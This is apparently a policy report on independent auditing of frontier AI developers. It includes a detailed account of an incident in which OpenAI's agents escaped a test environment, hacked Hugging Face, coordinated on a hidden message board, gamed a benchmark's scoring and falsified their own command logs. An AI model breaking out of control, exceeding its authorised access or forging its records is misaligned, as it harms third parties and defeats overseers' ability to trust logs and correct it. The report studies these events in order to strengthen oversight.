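Developers object that deeper access could expose trade secrets and private information, and make their models easier to copy. Sharing the weights carries the most risk. But Goyal and colleagues point out that ordinary API access already lets people extract some training text, infer technical details, and train a rival model on the outputs. Companies accept these risks from paying customers, so they cannot reasonably treat every auditor's request as a new kind of risk.

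Developers could also give auditors internal access without handing over the weights, for example through the isolated testing environments that Apollo suggests. In Goyal and colleagues' lie-detection test, one layer near the output provided nearly all the benefit on most models, so a developer could show auditors the activity in that layer and keep the rest private. This would probably be enough to detect familiar kinds of lie, but the poor results on unfamiliar ones are a reason not to limit auditors to one layer in every case.

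Queries can sometimes fully replace access to a model's internals. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted faults in 24 small models that predict how stroke patients will fare, and mixed them with eight sound ones. GPT‑6 Astra could request predictions for any patient it invented but could not see inside the models, and it found the planted fault in 69 of 72 audits. Access to the weights of two networks barely improved its description of them, which accounted for 95.1 per cent of the variation in their output with the weights and 94.7 per cent without them.

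The same auditor also reported many other problems. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of these reports, and 60 per cent failed a test they had set in advance, though most of the failures described real features that were too small to count. About 15 per cent described something not in the model. A regulator who acted on such a list without checking it would make many false accusations.

These models take 25 facts about a patient, so an auditor can explore them fairly thoroughly. A chatbot accepts almost any text, and a fault might appear only after a phrase that no auditor thinks to try. Extra computing can help auditors search, as it did when Anthropic pooled its agents' findings, but those agents already had access to internal tools and training data. On AuditBench's hardest models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, whether it examined the model's internals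 or generated more prompts.

Goyal and colleagues therefore want audit rules to specify access, data and computing power together for each purpose. The graded levels of assurance that Brundage and colleagues propose would be more informative if they also specified all three. An auditor measuring bias should probably ask for more queries before asking for the weights. An auditor looking for deception has a much stronger case for internal access and fine-tuning, and at minimum needs to query the model. But Goyal and colleagues note that the outside investigators of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident could not query the main model involved.

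## The outside investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when some of its AI agents got out of their isolated test environment. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. Outsiders could not have tested the main model involved for this failure, because OpenAI had never released it. Most of the evidence was in OpenAI's logs. OpenAI let three outside researchers read part of it, on terms that OpenAI largely set.

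### How the incident became public

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. It knew that an autonomous agent was responsible but, as Willison notes, did not yet know which language model the agent ran on. OpenAI's security team received its first alert on 19 July and connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

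OpenAI released details of the incident gradually over the next month. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about it at a round table on 23 July. A few days later, Hugging Face published a 23-page report. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted that report with the little that OpenAI had released. At a security conference on 5 August, OpenAI revealed that the agents had coordinated through a secret message board. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report and the outside researchers published a 91-page analysis.

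Hugging Face could reconstruct the roughly 17,600 actions the agents took on its servers over two and a half days. But outsiders needed OpenAI's records to learn why the agents took those actions and how they had organised themselves.

### The terms

The three researchers describe their terms in unusual detail. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that they reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which had reviewed OpenAI's gpt-oss tests a year earlier, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They agreed to answer seven questions:

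- Which models took part?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- What was their reasoning?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they work together?
- Did the test itself contribute to the behaviour?

OpenAI requested the last of the seven questions. The other six closely resemble ones METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI also chose the period to be examined, 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the records the researchers read were from 7 July or later.

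The investigators planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises but spent six, over three visits. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models on the data. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search the company's systems themselves and had to ask for each dataset. They also could not query the main model, which powered about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted this model and that its own researchers could not use it either.

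The evidence improved greatly between visits. OpenAI first provided about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and then about 200 more. To check whether these were complete, Wijk and colleagues picked random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. They could trace only three of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and found that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity.

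It then invited the researchers back and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, selected by a simple search like one they had proposed. They already had some of these transcripts. This time they traced 99 of 100 random messages to an agent. They estimate that the final collection of about 1,300 transcripts covers slightly more than 90 per cent of what the agents did on the board in that period.

Nobody could have read all the transcripts in six days, since many ran to millions of tokens. The researchers gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also powered about 5 per cent of the agents under investigation. It made errors that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. The researchers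 saw no sign that the model lied to them, but they doubt they would have noticed if it had. Having another company's model repeat some of the reading would have been a useful check.

Before publication, OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the researchers' private report to the company contained more than 100. It also commented on successive drafts between 2 and 24 August.

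### Two accounts of the same events

The researchers' account and OpenAI's largely agree, but this confirms less than agreement between independent accounts would. Both rely mainly on OpenAI's logs, and OpenAI drew on the researchers' findings when it wrote its report. Hugging Face, a more independent source, reported cutting off the agents' access on 13 July, and the transcripts support that date.

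The outside investigation mainly added figures on how many agents were involved and how they behaved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary of its technical report, describes a "swarm" of agents without giving its size. Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents in the attack. OpenAI also quotes several agents that objected or "walked away", and suggests that some ethical boundaries remained active. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that were already using the board when the attack began and found that over 90 per cent quickly joined in. They also searched every transcript for attempts to warn a human and found none, though between three and six agents briefly considered it. OpenAI's examples are genuine, but a reader who saw only those could easily think that refusal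 was common.

Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how a test was scored, and that many already had a way to produce its answers. Early reports, based on OpenAI's first statements, had described the agents as stealing the answers. OpenAI's August account includes both motives.

The most important addition is that in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total, an agent had falsified part of the record of the commands it ran. All the cases the researchers found were small trials, but they acknowledge that more skilful forgeries would have been harder to detect. OpenAI's summary does not mention the falsification, though it affects how far anyone can trust the logs. The researchers learned of it only on their third visit and would have missed it if the investigation had ended after two days, as planned.

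Taken together, the two accounts also suggest that OpenAI's models had solved some tasks in the test, a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym, in unintended ways. According to Wijk and colleagues, its creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be hacked in the intended way. OpenAI says that before the incident its models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent. If both figures are right, the models had at some point given correct answers to at least about 70 tasks that had no intended solution, presumably by cheating or finding some other flaw.

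### Questions outside the scope

The agreement excluded most questions about causes and blame. On these, the public has OpenAI's answers without the researchers' verification.

| Question the researchers could not take up | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|
| How did the behaviour arise in training? | Cheating and unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model |
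| Was it part of a wider pattern? | Agents had improvised a message board as early as 12 May |
| What happened to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July? | By 19 July agents had full administrator access to a research cluster |
| Were the safeguards adequate? | The test ran without the protections OpenAI uses for customers or its monitoring of the models' reasoning |
| Did OpenAI investigate and respond well? | Staff saw warning signs in late May, but the leaders handling a related incident on 5 July did not know about the message board |
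| Will its remedies work? | It has announced stronger isolation, compulsory monitoring and training that rewards models for stopping when a task is impossible |

The researchers also could not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or whether they used the same board to attack other companies.

OpenAI's account is more credible because some of its answers damage the company. The main finding of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), for example, came from OpenAI's own technical report. But the favourable claims in the account are still unchecked. OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It also says that during the investigation it used hindsight to improve its monitor's ability to catch this kind of behaviour. If the current system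 includes those improvements, its success on this incident is weak evidence of how it would handle a different one.

OpenAI also reports that models can become over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they run with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, based on a test it created after the incident. An outside investigator with access to the models could have repeated both tests, but the agreement did not allow investigators to examine safeguards.

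### The dispute over the word "independent"

Critics argued that the investigation was not independent, because OpenAI could edit the report and the researchers need the company's goodwill to investigate the next incident. Some wanted an outside body with the same access and editorial freedom as air crash investigators.

The complaint about editing is partly right. OpenAI could remove facts from the report, but the researchers could disclose that it had done so. They state at the top that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". One note marks where OpenAI removed context about how the main model was trained and used. These terms are better than those of the gpt-oss review, in which OpenAI had the right to approve METR's text. But the statement covers only redactions. The researchers also changed the report's "structure, emphasis,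 clarity, and tone" after feedback from OpenAI, and readers cannot see the original wording.

Dependence on future access is the more serious problem, and the researchers largely concede it. They write that METR relies on good working relationships with companies, and that they knew they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. These concerns affected some of their decisions while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. Disclosing the pressure was honest, but readers cannot tell which passages it softened. The free credits matter much less, because they paid for analysing the data and gave the researchers no income to protect.

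Critics also objected to the investigation's narrow scope, and the terms support their objection. The agreement left out three subjects that METR's earlier proposal had included: the causes in training, the wider pattern of behavior, and the agents' willingness to do worse.

Wijk and colleagues call their investigation "an excellent precedent", and they have a good case on access to evidence. OpenAI brought them in while its own inquiry was still under way, showed them over a thousand unredacted transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and supplied more when they found gaps. They reached their own conclusions about the evidence, but OpenAI decided which events they could examine. That is a poor precedent for setting the scope of an investigation, because another company could cite it to keep its training methods and its managers' decisions out of an inquiry.

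OpenAI also did not have to invite the outside investigators. According to Goyal and colleagues, California's AI safety law did not even require it to report the incident to the authorities.

### METR's proposals for later incidents

METR published its proposals on 28 July, the day before the agreement with OpenAI. Under the proposals, as The Decoder describes them, AI companies would keep systematic logs of cases in which agents act against their developers' or users' intentions, and independent researchers would lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst cases. METR had documented 44 such cases in a May report on internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Without shared logs, outsiders cannot tell whether the behaviour in July was rare or whether similar behaviour usually goes unnoticed.

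The OpenAI investigation met some of METR's conditions and missed others.

| What METR wants investigators to have | What they had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to recreate events | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly complete for one week |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
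| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None |
| Ideally, experiments that remove some training data to see what changes | None |
| Scope to judge the developer's remedies | None |

Running the main model would probably have added the most to the investigation. The researchers could have changed one condition at a time, for instance replacing an impossible task with a solvable one, to see whether the agents still looked for ways to cheat. Transcripts record what an agent wrote before it acted, but they are much weaker evidence of what it would have done under different conditions.

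OpenAI had a reasonable argument for keeping the model switched off, since the model had just broken into the systems of OpenAI, Hugging Face and others. Investigators could run it in a more secure environment, but OpenAI had also thought its environment in July was secure. A developer will also want to protect trade secrets when outsiders ask to search its training data. The developer could run searches that the investigators design and return only the results, but the investigators would then have to trust the developer to run them properly.

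METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower first inquiry to establish basic facts quickly. The August report fits that description. A longer inquiry into causes has not followed, at least in public. In late November, Goyal and colleagues still described the six-day exercise as the only external investigation. The leading developers' newer commitments to host permanent outside evaluators might make a longer inquiry easier to arrange.

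### California's lawsuit

State officials can investigate a company without its invitation. In August the Alabama Attorney General (2026) ordered OpenAI to appear and produce records about the intrusion. According to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*, the state demanded the name of everyone at the company who had raised a safety concern, whereas METR and Redwood had only asked to speak to researchers. Alabama's demand could reveal who knew about the warning signs and when, but employees may be less willing to report a problem if their names could be given to a prosecutor.

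California opened its own investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). On 16 November the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleges that it misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without adequate safeguards, which he says makes it a "public nuisance" under state law. He wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the risky practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

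*California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the complaint's central claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. No court has ruled on these allegations. Whether the attack was foreseeable depends heavily on what staff knew between late May and early July, and on why OpenAI restarted its tests after the 5 July incident. The invited researchers could not examine either question.

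OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesman listed the publication of independent reports among the steps the company had taken since July. OpenAI was entitled to mention them, but the METR and Redwood report did not assess the conduct that California is suing over, and critics had worried about exactly this use of the word "independent".

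The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigation. Bonta says the company answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If Bonta's description is accurate, three invited researchers saw far more in under three weeks than the state obtained by subpoena in nearly seven. When a company wants to cooperate, outside investigators can get information faster by invitation than by subpoena.

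A lawsuit gives the state stronger means to get what OpenAI would rather keep. Its lawyers can:

- demand internal messages, test records and earlier warnings;
- question employees and executives under oath;
- challenge redactions before a judge, who can penalise the company for defying an order;
- ask the judge to make OpenAI preserve evidence, possibly including the encrypted model.

OpenAI can object that a demand is too broad or would expose trade secrets, and the judge may let the state see a document but keep it from the public. The process is also slow. In the lawsuits over ChatGPT conversations, a San Francisco court paused new disclosure motions for months while it organised the cases. If California and OpenAI settle early, much of the evidence may never become public. If the state gets the transcripts, it will need experts to interpret the same millions of tokens that Wijk and colleagues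 gave to GPT-5.6 Sol.

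## Auditors hired by the companies and the White House accord

OpenAI let outsiders examine the Hugging Face incident after the attack. A regular audit would look for weaknesses before anything went wrong, but the company would usually choose the auditor, pay for the work and decide what to reveal. In autumn 2026 Anthropic gave outside evaluators a desk in its offices, and six companies promised the White House that they would hire external auditors. It is still unclear how independent these auditors must be and how much the public will learn from them.

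### What an audit would cover

Brundage and colleagues published the most detailed proposal in January 2026. They want auditors to check a company's claims and to compare its practices with its own policies, the applicable rules and the best practice in the industry. The audits would cover four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks;
- unintended behaviour, such as a model pursuing the wrong goal;
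- theft of models or user data, or tampering with them;
- social harms that emerge from wide use, such as addiction to chatbots.

Auditors would assess the whole company, because a finding that is correct about one product can be misleading about the rest of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. An auditor might test the main chatbot and miss an internal model with broader permissions, or test a configuration that the company changes a week later. A company might also protect its public service well but store the model's weights carelessly, so a thief could run the model without filters. OpenAI's July incident supports this approach, since an audit of ChatGPT would have missed the unreleased model involved. Auditors would therefore also examine computing hardware and how the company makes decisions, including whether staff cut corners.

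### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state an AI Assurance Level (AAL), which indicates how much confidence readers should place in the conclusions. At each higher level, the auditor sees more and relies less on unverified claims.

| Level | Length and rough cost | Main access | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Requests to several versions of a model, with filters on and off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company states |
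| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access, samples of logs and training data, decision records, staff interviews | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Weights, training data, continuous monitoring, and any system or decision the auditor asks about | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
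| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, tests of the hardware and inspections at short notice | That no unknown flaw or wholly new trick defeats the checks |

The costs are very rough estimates. An AAL-1 audit can find glaring failures, and an AAL-2 audit can also find carelessness or cherry-picked test results, but neither is likely to catch a company that lies systematically. AAL-3 should expose most concealment. AAL-4 is meant to work even against a rich and determined cheat, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments might need it to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

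In January 2026 only AAL-1 was achievable. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year if companies invested in ways to protect their secrets during an audit. They thought AAL-3 was very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, but that these might become achievable in early and late 2027, respectively, if large investments began soon.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The minimum is low because an AAL-1 auditor accepts the company's account largely at face value, which a sceptical reader most wants an auditor to avoid. They acknowledge that some other industries would not call this an audit.

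### Testing one claim at each level

Suppose a developer claims that its biological weapons filter runs on all traffic. An AAL-1 auditor could send forbidden questions through the API with the filter on, then repeat them with it off. If the model answers only when the filter is off, the filter exists and works on API traffic. For other routes, such as the company's apps and the cloud platforms that resell the model, the auditor would rely on a written statement from the company.

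An AAL-2 auditor would look for direct evidence about those routes. The auditor could sample logged requests, check that each has a filter decision attached, and interview the engineers who maintain the system. But a random sample can easily miss a small product. If 0.1 per cent of requests bypass the filter, a sample of 1,000 has a 37 per cent chance of containing none of them (0.999^1000). A sample of 3,000 reduces that chance to 5 per cent. Listing every product and sampling each separately would be better. Neither method would detect an unfiltered service that the company leaves off the list.

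At AAL-3, software under the auditor's supervision would monitor the traffic continuously and raise an alert whenever a request had no filter decision. The auditor could also compare the computing power the company uses with the traffic it reports, since a large difference might indicate an unlisted service. At AAL-4, the auditor would require further proof before trusting the logs. Secure chips would attest to the filter software they had loaded, the records would show any tampering, and several independent teams would inspect the data centres without warning.

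A company can also make a false claim in good faith. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reader's commentary on the report of that name, says Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month classifier gap that affected its rating of chemical and biological risk. If an AAL-1 auditor had asked about that classifier during those months, the company would probably have given a sincere but wrong answer. An AAL-2 auditor with the right logs might have found the gap. AAL-2 is therefore worth the extra money even for a company everyone believes is honest.

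### What METR could see and what it could publish

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, launched a non-profit called AVERI in January 2026 to promote audits of this kind. It raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026) reports that AVERI accepts API credits but not cash from frontier developers. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as mainly a think tank, with plans for pilot audits that would take the field "from 0 to 1 rather than 1 to 100". Those pilots had not yet begun, so most of the practical evidence from 2026 comes from METR.

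METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, one on misaligned models in high-stakes settings and the other on the risks of using AI to automate research. For the second review, Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's May review of the February report, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), had been more critical. It concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low.

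Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November review, but METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion study of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

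METR could still state its main conclusions about risk freely, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But readers have to trust its judgement on most of the evidence. That trust matters more than usual because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), from an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, could state that nothing important to its conclusions was missing apart from redactions noted in the text.

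### Evaluators inside the company

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. He immediately committed Anthropic to this. The evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Anthropic's published reports already ran to hundreds of pages, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, takes this as an admission that a long report may be incomplete.

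Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives a practical reason for the change. Outside evaluators have usually tested the final version of a model shortly before release, and such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has a stake in the idea because it has been taking steps to become an embedded evaluator, but its argument about timing is sound.

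A team of six people from METR started at Anthropic in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, and that Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic can require METR to redact some sensitive findings. The November assessment showed that these terms are compatible, since METR can tell the public whether a risk is high or low even if Anthropic removes much of the evidence needed to check that conclusion.

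| | Access | Money | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVERI's pilots | Still at the planning stage in January 2026 | Takes API credits but no cash from frontier developers | Still at the planning stage |
| METR's review of the August report | Private version of the report and extensive internal data | METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, partly to fund risk assessments | METR publishes; Anthropic can redact non-public information, and METR can say that it did |
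| METR's embedded team | Company equipment, workspace and internal tools | The same METR funding is available for risk assessments | METR publishes without a veto; Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Accenture | Comparable to an employee's | Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years | No agreed standard for reporting |

The funding figure for METR comes from an August announcement in METR's own list of updates. The terms for Accenture come from Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see and no settled system for funding them.

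METR's review had access similar to that of an AAL-2 audit, though it covered only one section of a report. The embedded team has some features of AAL-3, since its access is ongoing and it can watch the company make decisions. But an AAL-3 audit also requires authority to examine any area of concern, several accredited auditors, an oversight body that receives the unredacted reports, and payment from someone other than the audited company. Anthropic's arrangement goes far beyond a few weeks of API access but is still some way short of AAL-3.

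### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the parent of xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that the two-page document asks of companies that train and deploy frontier models:

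1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, and keep them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

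The accord creates no legal duty and sets no penalty. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already questioned whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Responding to Amodei's essay, he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow down and was about to sell shares to the public. The criticism fits the accord better than it fits Amodei, who asked governments to require embedded evaluators at other companies. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposed putting both auditing and embedded evaluators into law.

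The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published dates it had agreed with the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| What each company should have | Deadline |
|---|---|
| An in-house team that watches over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| An external auditor under contract | 31 December 2026 |
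| A public plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Its own minimum standards for these controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent directors (an aim, not a firm promise) | 31 January 2027 |

Oddly, the deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the deadline for the standards the auditor will judge the company against. An auditor could use that month to plan the work and object to weak drafts, but the standards are internal, so each company can still choose an easy one. The board committees will also probably meet before they have much to read, because even an AAL-1 audit usually takes several weeks and an AAL-2 audit takes months.

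The timetable sets no deadline for auditors to finish. The accord sends their reports to the board but does not require a company to publish them. It also does not define an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of vastly different rigour, because the accord leaves qualifications, independence and conflicts of interest undefined. Under the published terms, a company could meet the commitment by hiring a consultancy that had helped design its controls, asking it to test one model for three weeks, and showing the result only to its own directors.

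Some signatories are likely to do much better than the minimum. Anthropic already has METR in its offices. OpenAI let one person from METR and one from Redwood Research spend three weeks attacking its internal monitoring system, and in October METR reported that they had found several new vulnerabilities. That was a valuable test of one safeguard, but much narrower than assessing whether all the company's controls work.

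### Who pays the auditor

Many of the people who debate these rules also sell or carry out assessments. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and discloses this in her article. She wants minimum qualifications and, where appropriate, accreditation, which would probably bring her firm more business. The 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues has co-authors from METR, Apollo, the testing company UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company, which offers a certification for AI agents. People with these ties have less reason to ask whether audits are worth the cost, though their arguments may still be right.

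Auditors have a reason to please a client who can replace them. Brundage and colleagues say payment should never depend on the result, but admit this is not enough, since an auditor may expect favourable findings to bring more work or continued access. In other industries, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than about 10 or 15 per cent of its fees. This limit is hard to meet in such a small market. If one specialist firm audited all six signatories for equal fees and had no other clients, each would provide about 17 per cent of its income.

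A large firm can easily stay below the limit and still have conflicts of interest. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could receive $200 million a year from Anthropic without depending on it. But Accenture's business is helping companies and governments deploy AI, so it may want good relations with a leading developer regardless of audit fees. Brundage and colleagues would limit this problem by strictly separating assurance work from consulting and making auditors disclose their commercial ties.

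Paying auditors differently would address the cause more directly. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators, because safety claims now rest on companies' own tests or on vendors they select. If developers paid into a common fund and the body assigned the auditors, a company could not drop one for an unwelcome report. Someone would have to make the companies contribute, and the accord has no power to do so.

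Insurers and business customers could also demand audits, as Brundage hopes. They would lose money if an audit missed a serious fault, so they have reason to prefer a strict auditor, but they may care less about harm to people who are not customers. An auditor funded by donations doesn't need to charge fees, but it depends on its donors. Brundage argues that the AI company employees who gave money to AVERI want more accountability. That may well be true, but critics will still ask about any shares those employees hold.

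Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on alternative payment models by the end of 2026. The accord's signatories have to hire their auditors by the same date, and most will presumably pay them in the usual way.

### Getting too close

Auditors can lose their independence even when no money is involved. Embedded evaluators share an office with the people they assess, come from the same small profession, and need the company's cooperation every day. After a year, they may start to find the company's assumptions reasonable. Researchers who study regulation call this cultural capture.

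Amodei's comparison with banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees, is only partly helpful. A bank supervisor works for a public authority that the bank cannot dismiss, whereas Anthropic invited METR and, as far as its announcements show, could end the arrangement.

METR's record so far is some evidence against capture. It publicly rejected the reasoning in Anthropic's February report, and Anthropic still invited it in five months later. But by early December the embedded team had been working for less than two months, too short a time for the effects of familiarity to show.

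The usual protections against conflicts of interest are public registers of interests and cooling-off periods, which make people wait before they move between an auditor and a company it audits. These are hard to apply strictly because so few people understand frontier models, and many of those who do have worked for one of the companies or own shares in one. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, and let recent employees contribute only as subcontractors with a narrow technical task. This is a sensible compromise, provided the subcontractor does not end up doing the real work under the lead auditor's name.

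### Secret evidence

Redaction is harder to fix, because developers have legitimate secrets and auditors can leak them. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models and later probed its public infrastructure. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. As more auditors get the kind of access employees have, they will become more attractive targets.

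People who rely on a financial audit do not see the underlying documents either. But in the United States, the auditors of listed companies answer to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal and which can inspect their work. Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit to oversee AI auditors. The government would approve its standards, and the non-profit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. In their plan for AAL-3, an oversight body would also read the unredacted reports. Such a body could have examined the evidence Anthropic removed in November and told the public whether METR's conclusions followed from it, without revealing anything to competitors.

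Brundage and colleagues also propose that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst about whatever it could not see. This would give companies an incentive to share evidence with auditors, but it would not stop them from redacting that evidence afterwards.

### Few experts and no agreed standard

The six signatories had four weeks from the December announcement to hire an auditor, and those without one will find few candidates. Desai notes that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance professionals know how to examine controls and evidence, and that neither skill automatically qualifies someone for the whole job. Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor, such as a large accounting firm, take responsibility for the report and bring in specialists from a group like SecureBio. This could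 increase the supply of auditors fairly quickly, but a lead auditor who doesn't understand the specialists' work could not judge its quality.

Accreditation can establish that an auditor is competent and follows proper procedures. AEF-1, a first standard of this kind, covers issues including conflicts of interest and the auditor's freedom to choose its methods. But in January, Brundage and colleagues found no accepted, detailed criteria for judging a frontier AI system. An accredited auditor can therefore still lack an agreed basis for deciding whether a company's safeguards are good enough.

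Greater access does not solve this, a point reflected in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). EconoTimes reports a similar view from Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, on METR's arrangement with Anthropic. She holds that the evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests a way to start without a complete standard. Evaluators would take a developer's specific safety claims, try to verify or disprove them, and publish the result. The claim that a filter runs on all traffic suits this method well because its truth doesn't depend on what level of risk is acceptable. However, a developer can avoid making claims it might fail, or word them vaguely, so auditors would need the freedom to propose claims of their own.

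Audits also go out of date. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) reports the concern that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. METR published its view of Anthropic's 15 July models 113 days later, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 four days after that. Brundage and colleagues want each audit to specify which model version, filters and products it covers, so that the certificate lapses or is reviewed when any of these changes significantly. An embedded team could do this much more easily than a visiting one because it would know about most changes in advance.

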